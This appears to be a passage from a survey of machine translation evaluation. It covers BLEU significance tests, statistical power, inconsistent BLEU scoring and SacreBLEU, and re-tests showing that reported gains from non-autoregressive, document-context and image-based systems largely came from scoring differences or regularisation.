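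Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found that the comparison between the bootstrap and randomization tests was flawed because the published bootstrap procedure counted large gaps in only one direction, while the randomization procedure counted them in both. Doubling the bootstrap's p-values makes the comparison fair, and the difference between the tests then almost disappears.

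| Version compared with version 1 | Randomization | Bootstrap, as published | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Even with the randomization test, four of the five pairs had p-values at or below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the versions may not have been as equal as Riezler and Maxwell intended.

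Graham and colleagues could not be sure that the 2005 experiment had used the procedure as published, so they ran their own. They applied paired bootstrap resampling, an ordinary two-system bootstrap and approximate randomization to the WMT 2012 systems for translating between Spanish and English. With BLEU, all three tests agreed on whether the difference was significant for all 121 pairs of systems at each of three thresholds. With the other metrics, the tests disagreed on at most two pairs.

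Whether researchers run a test therefore matters much more than which one they choose. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post with later updates, notes that SacreBLEU has offered both tests since version 2.0, so researchers can now run them without writing any code.

### Variation between training runs

Neither test accounts for random variation in training. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (2011), Clark, Dyer and colleagues measured how this variation affects statistical systems tuned with minimum error rate training. The search for the best settings involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different settings.

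Clark and colleagues compared a baseline with a second, presumably better system on Chinese–English, and did the same with two other systems on German–English. They tuned each Chinese–English system 300 times and each German–English system 50 times. The second system's average score was 1.5 BLEU higher than the baseline's on Chinese–English (49.9 against 48.4) and 0.2 higher on German–English (18.7 against 18.5).

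Scores from individual runs varied around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU for Chinese–English and 0.1 to 0.2 for German–English. On German–English, this standard deviation was about as large as the gain. If the scores are normally distributed, these rounded figures imply that the better system would score below the baseline in nearly one in five comparisons of single runs.

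Significance tests on single runs worked correctly on the outputs being compared, but the p-values varied widely depending on which runs the researchers picked. When they paired a lucky baseline run with an unlucky run of the better system, the p-value was 0.25 on Chinese–English and 0.95 on German–English. With an unlucky baseline run and a lucky run of the better system, it was 0.0003 on Chinese–English and 0.003 on German–English.

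Clark and colleagues proposed tuning each system several times and including all the outputs in one randomization test, which swaps only translations of the same sentence. In 95% of their simulated experiments with five runs per system, the p-value lay between 0.001 and 0.034 for Chinese–English, so a researcher would almost always have found the gain significant. For German–English it lay between 0.001 and 0.38, and with 50 runs the upper end was still 0.33. They recommended at least three runs, and more for subtle gains.

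*Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair*, a 2026 paper on a language of north-east India, reads too much into a significance test. Minimum error rate training lowered the score by 2.50 BLEU, and the paper calls this effect robust because the bootstrap found it highly significant. The bootstrap shows that the choice of the 371 sentences cannot explain the drop, but it cannot show that another tuning run would have lowered the score as much. A drop of 3.22 BLEU in the opposite translation direction is better evidence on that point, since each direction needs its own tuning.

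Neural systems have the same problem with random seeds. *Statistical significance testing* advises researchers not to rely too much on these tests and to look for gains larger than the standard deviation or, ideally, ask human judges.

### How large a gain has to be

In *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) studied how large a BLEU gain usually has to be to pass a significance test, which is useful to a reader who has only the two scores. They used the output of 31 systems from WMT 2010, which had all translated the same 2,034 German sentences into English. They ran the bootstrap on pairs of systems and compared the BLEU gains with the p-values. To find a threshold, they took the pairs with p-values near 0.05 and calculated the gain that 95% of these pairs fell below.

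According to reading notes from ÚFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, the threshold for a significant BLEU difference was 0.37 for unrelated systems and 0.28 for related ones. The threshold is lower for related systems because they tend to do well and badly on the same sentences, so their scores rise and fall together from one resample to the next and the difference between them varies less.

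The effect is easiest to calculate for a metric that averages sentence scores. If both systems' sentence scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the average gap over n sentences is

variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance falls to a fifth and the standard error to 45% of its former value, so a gain less than half as large gives the same p-value. The formula does not apply exactly to BLEU, but a higher correlation still allows smaller gains to be significant. A method that changes a few translations, nearly all of them for the better, can produce a statistically significant gain that few readers would notice.

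In a blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, Brendan O'Connor, a language-processing researcher, objected that the graphs of gains against p-values show only "a basic statistical fact". A p-value is by definition the share of chance results at least as large as the observed one, so it must fall along a curve as the gain grows. This is a fair criticism of the attention paid to the shape of the curves. But readers can't work out from the definition how large a gain has to be to be significant on a particular test set, or how much the similarity of the systems matters.

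These thresholds do not apply to other test sets. They fall as test sets get larger, and they also vary with the texts and systems. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) found that every BLEU difference above 0.9 was significant, more than twice the 2010 threshold. Many researchers trusted any gain above 1 BLEU. Clark and colleagues suspected that this custom partly reflected an unspoken awareness that smaller gains often failed to reappear.

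### The chance of detecting a real gain

A BLEU gain that fails the significance test may still be real. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In Koehn's experiment, the test detected the half-point gap between Portuguese and Danish in only 3 of 10 test sets, even with 3,000 sentences in each.

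Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated statistical power for more modern systems. They simulated test sets because most translated text had already been used for training, which ruled out the ideal method of scoring pairs of systems on many fresh test sets. Their simulation builds on approximate randomization, in which swapping two translations can slightly change the BLEU gap. They measured these changes for four pairs of English–German systems on WMT test sets from 2016 to 2019. Between 9% and 19% of the swaps changed nothing, and the rest roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails.

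Card and colleagues then generated artificial test sets by drawing changes from this distribution, ran a randomization test on each, and counted how often the test detected the gap. With 2,000 sentences, a true difference of 1 BLEU had about a 75% chance of being significant. For the half-point gap in the invented paper, a normal approximation with their fitted values gives a chance of about 26%. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 9,000 sentences.

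Low power also makes statistically significant gains look too large. With the same fitted values, a gap on 2,000 sentences has to reach about 0.75 BLEU to be significant. If the true gain is 0.5, every significant result will overstate it, and the average one will be close to 1 BLEU. Publishing only significant gains would exaggerate progress even if every method worked.

These estimates may be too pessimistic for a typical paper. The four pairs differed by 1.3 to 7.6 BLEU, and most paired systems from different generations. A baseline and a slightly modified version produce more similar output, which makes a small gap easier to detect. This may be one reason the 2012 thresholds were so much lower, although all these figures come from translation between English and German.

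Human evaluations can also lack statistical power. Card and colleagues surveyed 41 papers with human ratings from a 2019 language-processing conference, most of them not specifically about translation. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. Given the variation between raters typical of their data, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale. A small human study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a BLEU gain is spurious.

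### Trying many variants

Suppose researchers try 20 changes to a baseline, none of which affects quality, and test each one with Koehn's one-sided rule. Each change has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the researchers have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gain. With a two-sided test, which divides the 5% between gains and losses, the chance of at least one false gain is still 40%.

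Riezler and Maxwell gave the general formula. With k comparisons and a threshold of p for each, the probability of at least one false difference is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A competition with 15 systems involves 105 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, testing every pair at a threshold of 0.05 would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one false difference. That figure holds only if the comparisons are independent, and comparisons of variants against the same baseline on the same sentences are not. The true probability is usually somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

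Researchers can compensate with a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives 0.0025 for each variant, which brings the chance of any false gain back to about 5%. But this also makes real gains harder to detect, and Riezler and Maxwell warned that with many comparisons a gain might have to be unrealistically large to pass. For such cases they recommended tests designed for multiple comparisons, such as Tukey's. Researchers can also choose the best variant on a separate development set and run only that one on the test set.

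Readers cannot make the correction if a paper reports only the variant that worked. *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, a set of lecture slides by O'Connor (2018), lists problems that a significance test does not model, including unpublished failures, tuning on the test set and the reuse of one test set across many papers. WMT test sets are especially exposed to such reuse because hundreds of researchers can try their ideas on the same few thousand sentences.

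### What a passed test establishes

If a BLEU difference is statistically significant, two equally good systems would rarely show a gap that large just because of which sentences were in the test set. The chance that the new system is better also depends on what share of the ideas researchers try are good, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that this chance is 96%.

Suppose 100 teams each test one idea on 2,000 sentences. Twenty of the ideas add half a BLEU point, and the other 80 add nothing. With 26% power, about five of the useful ideas will show a significant gain. In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, about two of the useless ideas will also show one. Two of the seven significant gains would be false, even though every team ran the test correctly. Koehn's 98% accuracy came from an experiment that included no useless ideas.

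The result also applies only to text like the test set. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined this with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. When they drew small test sets from a large collection of mixed texts, a parser that won with a p-value near 0.05 was also better on the whole collection 92% of the time. They then compared parsers on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* collection. Winners with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08 also won on another section 83% of the time, but on the mixed texts only 48% of the time. Even winners with p-values between 0.00125 and 0.0025 won on the mixed texts only 73% of the time. Translation systems may behave differently, but a significant gain on news is not good evidence of a gain on medical leaflets, for example.

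Finally, the test applies only to the metric it is run on. For a group of English–Russian systems at WMT 2022, the differences in BLEU were not significant, but nearly all the differences in COMET were. Only five translation directions had a single system that was significantly better on BLEU, chrF and COMET.

Graham and colleagues compared the tests' results with human judgements. They collected 82,100 ratings of adequacy and 62,400 of fluency from crowd workers, discarded unreliable ones, and worked out which systems people rated significantly higher. For Spanish–English, the significance test on BLEU matched the human ratings on 53 of 66 pairs of systems (80%). For English–Spanish, it matched on only 34 of 55 (62%), and with so few pairs they could not show that it did better than chance. However sophisticated the test, they wrote, "it will never make up for flaws in an underlying metric".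 In 2021, researchers were still disputing whether significance testing makes a BLEU gain a better guide to human preferences.

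## 2015 to 2022: BLEU scores that could not be compared between papers

A significance test requires the output of both systems. Between 2015 and 2022, many researchers instead compared their own BLEU score with one copied from an earlier paper, often without knowing how the earlier team had calculated it. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that scores for the same output could differ by up to 1.8 points between common ways of calculating BLEU, which is more than the improvement reported for many new methods.

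### How one output gets several scores

BLEU counts matching word sequences, so the score depends on tokenization, the step that splits text into words. Suppose the reference is "The vote, she said, was close." and a system writes "he" instead of "she". If the text is split only at spaces, punctuation stays attached to the words, as in "vote," and "close." The output then has six words and three four-word sequences, none of which match because all three contain "he". If punctuation marks count as separate words, the output has nine words and six four-word sequences, two of which match. The four-word precision rises from 0 to 33%, although the translation is the same.

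Papers use "tokenized BLEU" for scores where the researchers split the text themselves before scoring it, and "detokenized BLEU" for scores where they give plain text to a program that does the splitting. The names are confusing because both methods split the text. With tokenized BLEU, however, each team chooses its own tokenizer and usually applies it to the reference as well, which changes the word sequences that the output has to match.

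Several other choices affect the score:

- **Letter case:** Lowercasing the output and the reference turns "The" and "the" into a match.
- **Punctuation normalization:** This replaces variants such as curly quotation marks with one standard form. It added 1.2 points to one Chinese–English score when Marie and colleagues rescored WMT output.
- **Compound splitting:** This breaks a word such as "rich-text" into its parts, so that a system can get credit for one of them.
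- **Number of references:** Post scored one English–Finnish output at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.
- **Smoothing:** BLEU is zero if no four-word sequence matches, so many programs replace the zero with a small value. This seldom matters on a test set of thousands of sentences, where some sequences nearly always match.

Researchers could also compute BLEU by averaging sentence scores instead of pooling the counts over the test set. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found only one paper among 345 that did this, so it can explain few mismatches between papers' scores. For 492 system outputs, they report a mean score of 0.39 with averaging and 0.29 with pooling, on BLEU's original scale from 0 to 1. The 0.29 is doubtful because pooling over random resamples of the same sentences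 gave 0.43, and resampling should hardly change the mean.

### Post's comparison

Post scored the output of one online translation service at WMT 2017, in 12 translation directions, in several ways. One used the tokenizer from Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, and another added compound splitting. A third left tokenization to WMT's official scoring script. The table shows five of the directions.

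| Direction | Moses tokenizer | Moses tokenizer and compound splitting | WMT script | WMT script, lowercased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Russian–English | 36.4 | 36.7 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| English–Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| English–Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| English–Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 32.8 |

Excluding the lowercased scores, the gap between the highest and lowest score ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points and averaged about one point. The WMT script produced higher scores than the Moses tokenizer in nine translation directions and lower scores in three, so readers can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant.

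Many older neural systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced all other words with a marker for unknown words. Post also simulated researchers accidentally doing the same to the references, so that a marker in the output can match a marker in the reference. This raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post presented the case as hypothetical, but an early version of Post's own scripts had altered the references and shifted scores by half a point.

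Post examined seven influential papers from 2005 to 2017 to see whether readers could identify the settings behind a published score. Only three made it clear which general type of scoring they had used. The unclear cases included the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most later translation systems, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The Google paper named its scoring script and said it used tokenized BLEU to be comparable to previous work, but Post still could not tell whether the score was case-sensitive. In another case, a team mentioned only on a web page that it had split compound words.

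Some papers reported both tokenized and detokenized BLEU. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) lists the best English–French system of WMT 2014 at 37.0 tokenized and 35.8 detokenized. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reported 43.2 tokenized BLEU for a new English–French system, 1.7 points above the best earlier result in its table, 41.5. The new system's detokenized score was 41.4, and a reader who compared that with the earlier 41.5 would conclude that the new system was slightly worse.

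Papers could name the same test set but use different versions of it. WMT's 2014 English–German test set, the standard benchmark for years, has two versions. The organisers removed about 10% of the sentences during the evaluation because of errors, leaving 2,737, and later released a corrected version with about 3,000. Ott and colleagues used the full version, while *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) used the shorter one. Post found that many researchers did not know there were two versions.

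### SacreBLEU and its signature

Parsing researchers had avoided this problem for decades by sharing one scoring program, and Post released SacreBLEU to do the same for translation. The user names a test set and a language pair, and SacreBLEU downloads the source text for the system to translate. The user then gives SacreBLEU the translation as ordinary text. SacreBLEU splits the translation and the reference into tokens in the same way as the official WMT script and calculates the score, so the user never has to handle the reference.

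Researchers can include SacreBLEU's signature in their papers so that readers know the settings behind a score. An example from its documentation is `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `nrefs:1` | Each sentence has one reference. |
| `case:mixed` | Capital and lowercase letters count as different; `lc` would mean that the program lowercased the text. |
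| `eff:no` | The score always includes all four sequence lengths. The alternative, meant for single sentences, leaves out lengths without a match. |
| `tok:13a` | The program splits text like version 13a of the WMT script. |
| `smooth:exp` | If a sequence length has no matches, the program counts half a match instead of zero, then a quarter for the next such length, and so on. |
| `version:2.0.0` | This is the version of SacreBLEU. |

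The SacreBLEU signature can prevent a wrong comparison even within one paper. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports case-sensitive SacreBLEU scores in one table and case-insensitive scores in another, and the signatures in its footnotes record the difference.

People can still use SacreBLEU incorrectly. It accepts users' own reference files, expects untokenized text, and doesn't detect the language. In one documentation example, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with the Japanese one. The signature would show the difference in tokenizer, but it may omit the test set and language pair. The 2018 version included both, while the example signature above, from version 2.0.0, includes neither. A paper therefore has to state which test set it used and, for WMT 2014, which version.

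SacreBLEU also makes scores comparable only if both teams use it. Marie and colleagues describe researchers who compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, or who left out the signature. Because some languages need special treatment, *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used outside tools to prepare the text in nine languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Korean, and kept SacreBLEU's default tokenizer for most others. Its scores in those nine languages are comparable only with scores computed with the same tools.

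Many teams kept using the older Moses script, which requires users to split the text into tokens themselves. Since October 2017, the script has displayed a warning that its scores depend on the tokenizer, which is "unlikely to be reproducible from your paper". Researchers had a reason to ignore the warning, because switching to SacreBLEU would have made their scores harder to compare with the tokenized scores in earlier papers.

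### Why a copied score rules out a paired test

Paired bootstrap resampling and approximate randomization both work sentence by sentence, so they cannot be run on a published BLEU score, which is a single number for the whole test set. Marie and colleagues point out that a comparison with a score copied from another paper therefore lacks a significance test. Nearly 40% of the papers they examined from 2019 and 2020 made such comparisons.

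A rough unpaired test is possible with a copied score, but it is much weaker than a paired test. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, an English–German system scores 26.6 with a 95% margin of error of 0.6. If the copied score has the same margin and the two scores are treated as independent, the margin for their difference is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 points. If the two systems' sentence scores had a correlation of 0.7, a paired test would reduce that margin to roughly 0.46. The unpaired test would also be meaningless if the earlier team had scored its output differently.

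Researchers can run a paired test if the earlier team released its output or a trained model that can reproduce it. SacreBLEU can download some of the translations that teams submitted to WMT. Otherwise, researchers have to rebuild the earlier system, and they can avoid that work by copying its score.

### Non-autoregressive translation

Research on non-autoregressive translation shows how these problems can build up. Ordinary neural systems are autoregressive, meaning they produce a translation one word at a time and base each word on the previous ones. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) built a system that produced all the words at once, which made it about ten times faster and lowered its BLEU score by as little as 2.0 points.

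Translation quality is lower because the system predicts each word independently of the others. For example, "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a system that predicts both words at the same time may write "Danke Dank". To reduce this problem, researchers train non-autoregressive systems on translations produced by an autoregressive "teacher" system, because these translations vary less than human ones.

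Later papers tried to close the gap to the teacher. *Fully Non-autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu and Kong, 2020) reported 27.49 BLEU for English–German, against 27.48 for the teacher, with a system about 16.5 times as fast. *Non-Autoregressive Translation with Layer-Wise Prediction and Deep Supervision* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reported that its best system beat the teacher in three of four translation directions. Both papers used tokenized BLEU for these languages and compared their results with scores from earlier papers.

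#### Errors in the scoring

Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, retrained several of the main methods and scored them with SacreBLEU. They also rescored models released by earlier teams. The scores differed by up to 1.7 points depending on whether they used processed references, the original references or SacreBLEU.

Schmidt and colleagues found that one error in the English–German references used by Huang and colleagues had inflated the scores. Those references had passed through a vocabulary built from the teacher model's output, which contained no German quotation marks, so a marker for unknown words replaced the quotation marks in the references.

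The difference was much larger for English–Romanian. Earlier papers had removed diacritics, the marks that distinguish letters such as "ș" and "s", before scoring. Schmidt and colleagues kept them because correct Romanian requires them. Their teacher model scored 24.0, while Huang and colleagues had reported 33.7 for theirs. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the gap to diacritics and tokenization. Some of it may have other causes, since the two teams trained their teachers separately, but the scores still can't be compared directly.

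#### What remained under one protocol

The table compares published English–German scores, as Huang and colleagues list them, with the scores Schmidt and colleagues obtained. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) gives the system more positions than it needs and lets it leave some blank, so it doesn't have to predict the translation's length. GLAT (Glancing Transformer) shows the system some of the correct words during training.

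| System | Published score | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basic non-autoregressive | 17.69 | 21.2 |
| Basic with GLAT | 25.21 | 24.1 |
| CTC | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| CTC with GLAT | 27.20 | 25.7 |
| Autoregressive teacher | 27.48 | 26.8 |

Going by the published scores, the field gained 9.5 points between the basic system and CTC with GLAT. Under one protocol, the gain is 4.5 points. Of the 5-point difference, 3.5 points come from the basic system, which scored higher than in the published results. Better training is the likely reason, since Huang and colleagues had also retrained it and got 21.18 with tokenized BLEU. The other 1.5 points come from CTC with GLAT, which scored lower than in the published results, and it is hard to tell how much of that drop is due to scoring and how much to training.

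The order of the systems did not change, and the largest improvement, from CTC, remained. CTC alone added 3.1 to 4.9 points to the basic system in the four directions. The benefit of GLAT depended on the system it was added to. For English–German, it added 2.9 points to the basic system but only 0.2 to the CTC system. A reader who compared the published scores for CTC and for CTC with GLAT, which come from different papers, would have credited GLAT with 1.5 points.

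Because they had all the outputs, Schmidt and colleagues could also run paired bootstrap tests. They tested deep supervision, the part of Huang and colleagues' method that trains every layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, to predict the correct words. Adding it to CTC changed BLEU by −0.2 to +0.4 points, and the change was significant in only one of four translation directions. This does not refute the full method, which also passes each layer's prediction to the next layer. In the original experiments on a basic six-layer system, deep supervision alone added 0.66 points, and the two parts together added 1.54.

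Other design choices had spread from paper to paper without much testing. Many teams gave the system copies of the source words as a starting point, and the consensus seemed to be that this helped. When Schmidt and colleagues tried three versions of this technique on the basic English–German system, one raised the score by 0.7 points and the other two lowered it by 0.9 and 6.6. They also warned that researchers often tune such settings for their own method but not for its competitors, then credit the method with the gain.

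The speed claims also depended on a weak baseline. On a graphics processor, the teacher took 213 milliseconds per sentence and the fastest CTC systems took about 12, so they were roughly 18 times as fast. But an autoregressive system with most of its layers moved out of the part that generates words one at a time took about 80 milliseconds and translated almost as well as the teacher. The fastest CTC systems were only about 7 times as fast as that system on a graphics processor, and about 2.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

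#### Equal BLEU, unequal translations

With scoring and training controlled, the best non-autoregressive system scored 0.9 BLEU below the optimised autoregressive one on English–German and matched it on German–English. Schmidt and colleagues also showed both translations of each test sentence to professional translators, who scored them from 0 to 100. The autoregressive system led by 7.5 points on English–German and by 1.1 on German–English. Both leads were statistically significant, although the second is small and only one translator rated each sentence. The autoregressive system also had higher COMET scores in both directions.

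Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, found a similar pattern on a newer English–German test set. An autoregressive system scored 47.9 BLEU and their largest non-autoregressive one 47.8, but their COMET scores were 0.388 and 0.149. The BLEU scores are high partly because the test set had three references. Helcl and colleagues suspected that non-autoregressive systems make unusual errors that BLEU hardly penalises, but also that COMET might score these errors inaccurately because its training data contained few of them.

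The same paper shows how hard it was to give up copied scores. Helcl and colleagues criticised the field for weak baselines and its reliance on BLEU, but they also placed their own SacreBLEU score of 28.4 on the WMT 2014 test set next to Gu and Kong's 27.2 and described their result as state of the art. Gu and Kong had used tokenized BLEU and far less training data.

Human judges later supported the COMET results. *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer non-autoregressive system that scored 32.3 BLEU on German–English, against 32.0 for an autoregressive one. The autoregressive system scored significantly higher on COMET. Three translators then marked errors using MQM, and the weighted error total was 229 for the non-autoregressive system and 177 for the autoregressive one. The non-autoregressive system tended to repeat phrases,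 a fault that Li and colleagues say BLEU can easily miss.

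## 2017 to 2022: Reported gains that were tested again

Schmidt and colleagues retrained non-autoregressive systems in 2022 and found that part of the published progress came from differences in scoring. In most other re-tests from this period, researchers accepted the BLEU scores and examined whether the new method had caused the gain, which neither a significance test nor SacreBLEU can determine.

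Researchers usually repeat an experiment because they already doubt the result, and a failed re-test is easier to publish than a successful one. The cases below therefore can't show what share of published gains is false, but they help identify which missing check would have caught each mistake.

### Four techniques on a stronger baseline

Neural translation improved so quickly after 2014 that the baselines in many papers were much weaker than the systems people used. Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that some new techniques solved problems that better systems no longer had. They added four published techniques to a basic neural system and to a much better one.

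The basic system's vocabulary contained only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language. Denkowski and Neubig split rare words into smaller pieces, restarted the training with smaller steps, and averaged the predictions of three separately trained models (an ensemble). Together these changes raised BLEU by 3.9 to 5.6 points on five language pairs.

They tested the following techniques on two collections of TED talks:

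- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it can't simply memorise the training sentences.
- **Lexicon bias** favours output words that a separately learned dictionary suggests.
- **Pre-translation** gives the neural system a draft from an older statistical system along with the source sentence.
- **Data bootstrapping** cuts matching phrases out of the training sentences and adds them as extra examples.

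The table shows how much each technique changed the BLEU score. For pre-translation, the "basic" system already used word pieces.

| Technique | English–French, basic | English–French, strengthened | Czech–English, basic | Czech–English, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
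| Data bootstrapping | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Every technique improved the basic systems, but only data bootstrapping improved both strengthened ones, and its gain on English–French was tiny. The basic scores are averages of three training runs, but each strengthened score comes from a single ensemble, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between strengthened scores may be due to chance.

Denkowski and Neubig attribute the pattern to how the techniques work. Lexicon bias and pre-translation mainly help with rare words, which a system that uses word pieces already handles better. Pre-translation also pushes all three models in an ensemble towards the same draft, and averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. On English–French, pre-translation added 0.1 points to a single strong model and lowered the score only in the ensemble. Dropout kept its full benefit on Czech–English,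 which had only about half as many training sentences and a greater risk of memorisation.

The gains on the basic systems were probably real, and a significance test might have confirmed them, but they were not checked against a baseline comparable to the systems in use at the time.

### Context that noise could replace

Most translation systems of the 2010s worked on one sentence at a time, so they could not use earlier sentences to work out what a pronoun referred to. Several teams tried to fix this with a second encoder, a part of the network that processes the surrounding sentences. *Improving the Transformer Translation Model with Document-Level Context* (2018) describes one such method. Papers on these systems reported BLEU gains, often with small training sets, and attributed them to the added context.

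Kim, Tran and Ney (2019), in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, first reproduced the gain. When they let the system read the previous sentence, BLEU rose from 31.4 to 32.5 on English–Italian talks and from 28.9 to 30.3 on English–German news. They then used TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, to find the test sentences whose translations had moved closer to the reference. For each one, they checked whether the previous sentence could explain the improvement.

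| | English–Italian | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Improved sentences | 379 | 1,246 |
| Explained by a reference to something mentioned earlier | 21 | 2 |
| Explained by a word choice that suits the topic | 66 | 33 |
| No visible connection to the context | 292 | 1,211 |

In one German case, the previous sentence described a cocaine seizure, and only the system with context translated the word "raids". Such cases made up 7.5% of the improvements overall, 23% for Italian and 3% for German. Pronouns and similar references, the benefit that researchers advertised most, accounted for 23 of 1,625 sentences.

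Kim and colleagues next raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 in both kinds of system. The baseline without context rose to 33.7 on Italian and 32.3 on German, while the system with context reached 33.5 and 32.0. The higher dropout rate had improved the baseline two to three times as much as adding the second encoder had, and the second encoder no longer helped. It also didn't help an English–German system trained on far more data, which scored 40.2 without context and 39.9 with it. Kim and colleagues suspected that the extra encoder had mainly acted as regularisation, which means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely.

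To test this suspicion directly, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, trained systems whose second encoder received the real previous sentence, a string of random words, or the same fixed sentence every time. The table gives the BLEU scores for one of their two designs.

| Direction | Dropout | No context | Previous sentence | Random words | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
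| Chinese–English | 0.1 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| French–English | 0.1 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| English–German | 0.1 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| English–Russian | 0.1 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Chinese–English | 0.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| French–English | 0.3 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| English–German | 0.3 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| English–Russian | 0.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

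At the lower dropout rate, random words matched or beat the real context in all four directions. At the higher rate, the gains from context shrank in two directions but did not disappear, unlike in Kim and colleagues' work. Random words still produced about as much improvement, so the remaining gain is not good evidence that the system used the context either.

Li and colleagues also switched off the second encoder after training, and the English–German system trained with real context scored 31.0 either way. They then removed the second encoder and added random numbers to the output of the ordinary one during training. This gained 0.2 to 0.7 points over the baseline, at least as much as real context did in their other design.

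The original papers lacked a control, a version of the new system without the information meant to improve it. Adding one would have taken one more training run. Human evaluation of pronouns and consistency would also have been useful, as the 2006 critics had suggested for problems that barely affect BLEU scores.

Context may still be useful. Both re-tests relied mostly on small training sets and similar designs, and *Towards Making the Most of Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2020) reported gains of up to 2.1 BLEU over strong baselines with a system that draws on the whole document. The second encoder may also do more than add noise. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (Appicharla, Gain and Pal, 2023) tested such systems on ContraPro, a collection of sentences whose pronouns depend on context. A system could do well there even with random context, but an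 analysis of its internal representations suggested that the second encoder supplied usable information about the surrounding text.

### Images that the system ignored

Some researchers tried to improve the translation of image captions by giving the system the picture as input. *Good for Misconceived Reasons* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) re-examined this work on its standard data set, Multi30k, which has 29,000 training captions.

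Wu and colleagues first found that a smaller text-only system outscored two recent systems that used images. On the 2016 English–German test set, the systems with images had published scores of 39.8 and 39.7 BLEU, while a text-only system of the usual size, with 49 million adjustable parameters, scored 38.3. A network that large can easily overfit 29,000 short captions. When the researchers cut the text-only system to 2.6 million parameters, it scored 41.0.

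They copied those two scores from the original papers, so that comparison has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Their own experiments are better evidence. They rebuilt three earlier systems that use images and designed two new ones, all based on the small network. On the same test set, the five systems scored from 0.2 points below the text-only baseline to 0.9 points above it.

Wu and colleagues designed the new systems so that anyone could see how much they relied on the picture. In simplified form, the part of the network that combines text and image calculates

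combined representation = text + Λ × image

where Λ is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that the system learns. If the pictures helped, training should have kept these weights well above zero. They averaged more than 0.5 at the start of training and then fell steadily. In the system with the 0.9-point gain, the average on the test set was about 4.5 × 10⁻²¹. The system was multiplying the picture by practically nothing when it translated, and still scored higher than the baseline.

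Regularisation is again the likely explanation, since the images disturbed early training in a helpful way. To check this, Wu and colleagues replaced the image data with random numbers in three of the systems and compared the two versions on three test sets in two languages. Across these 18 comparisons, the systems with real images beat the text-only baseline 14 times, and those with random numbers did so 13 times. Compared directly, real images won 10 times and random numbers 8. A text-only system with well-chosen weight decay, another standard form of regularisation, did about as well as the systems with images.

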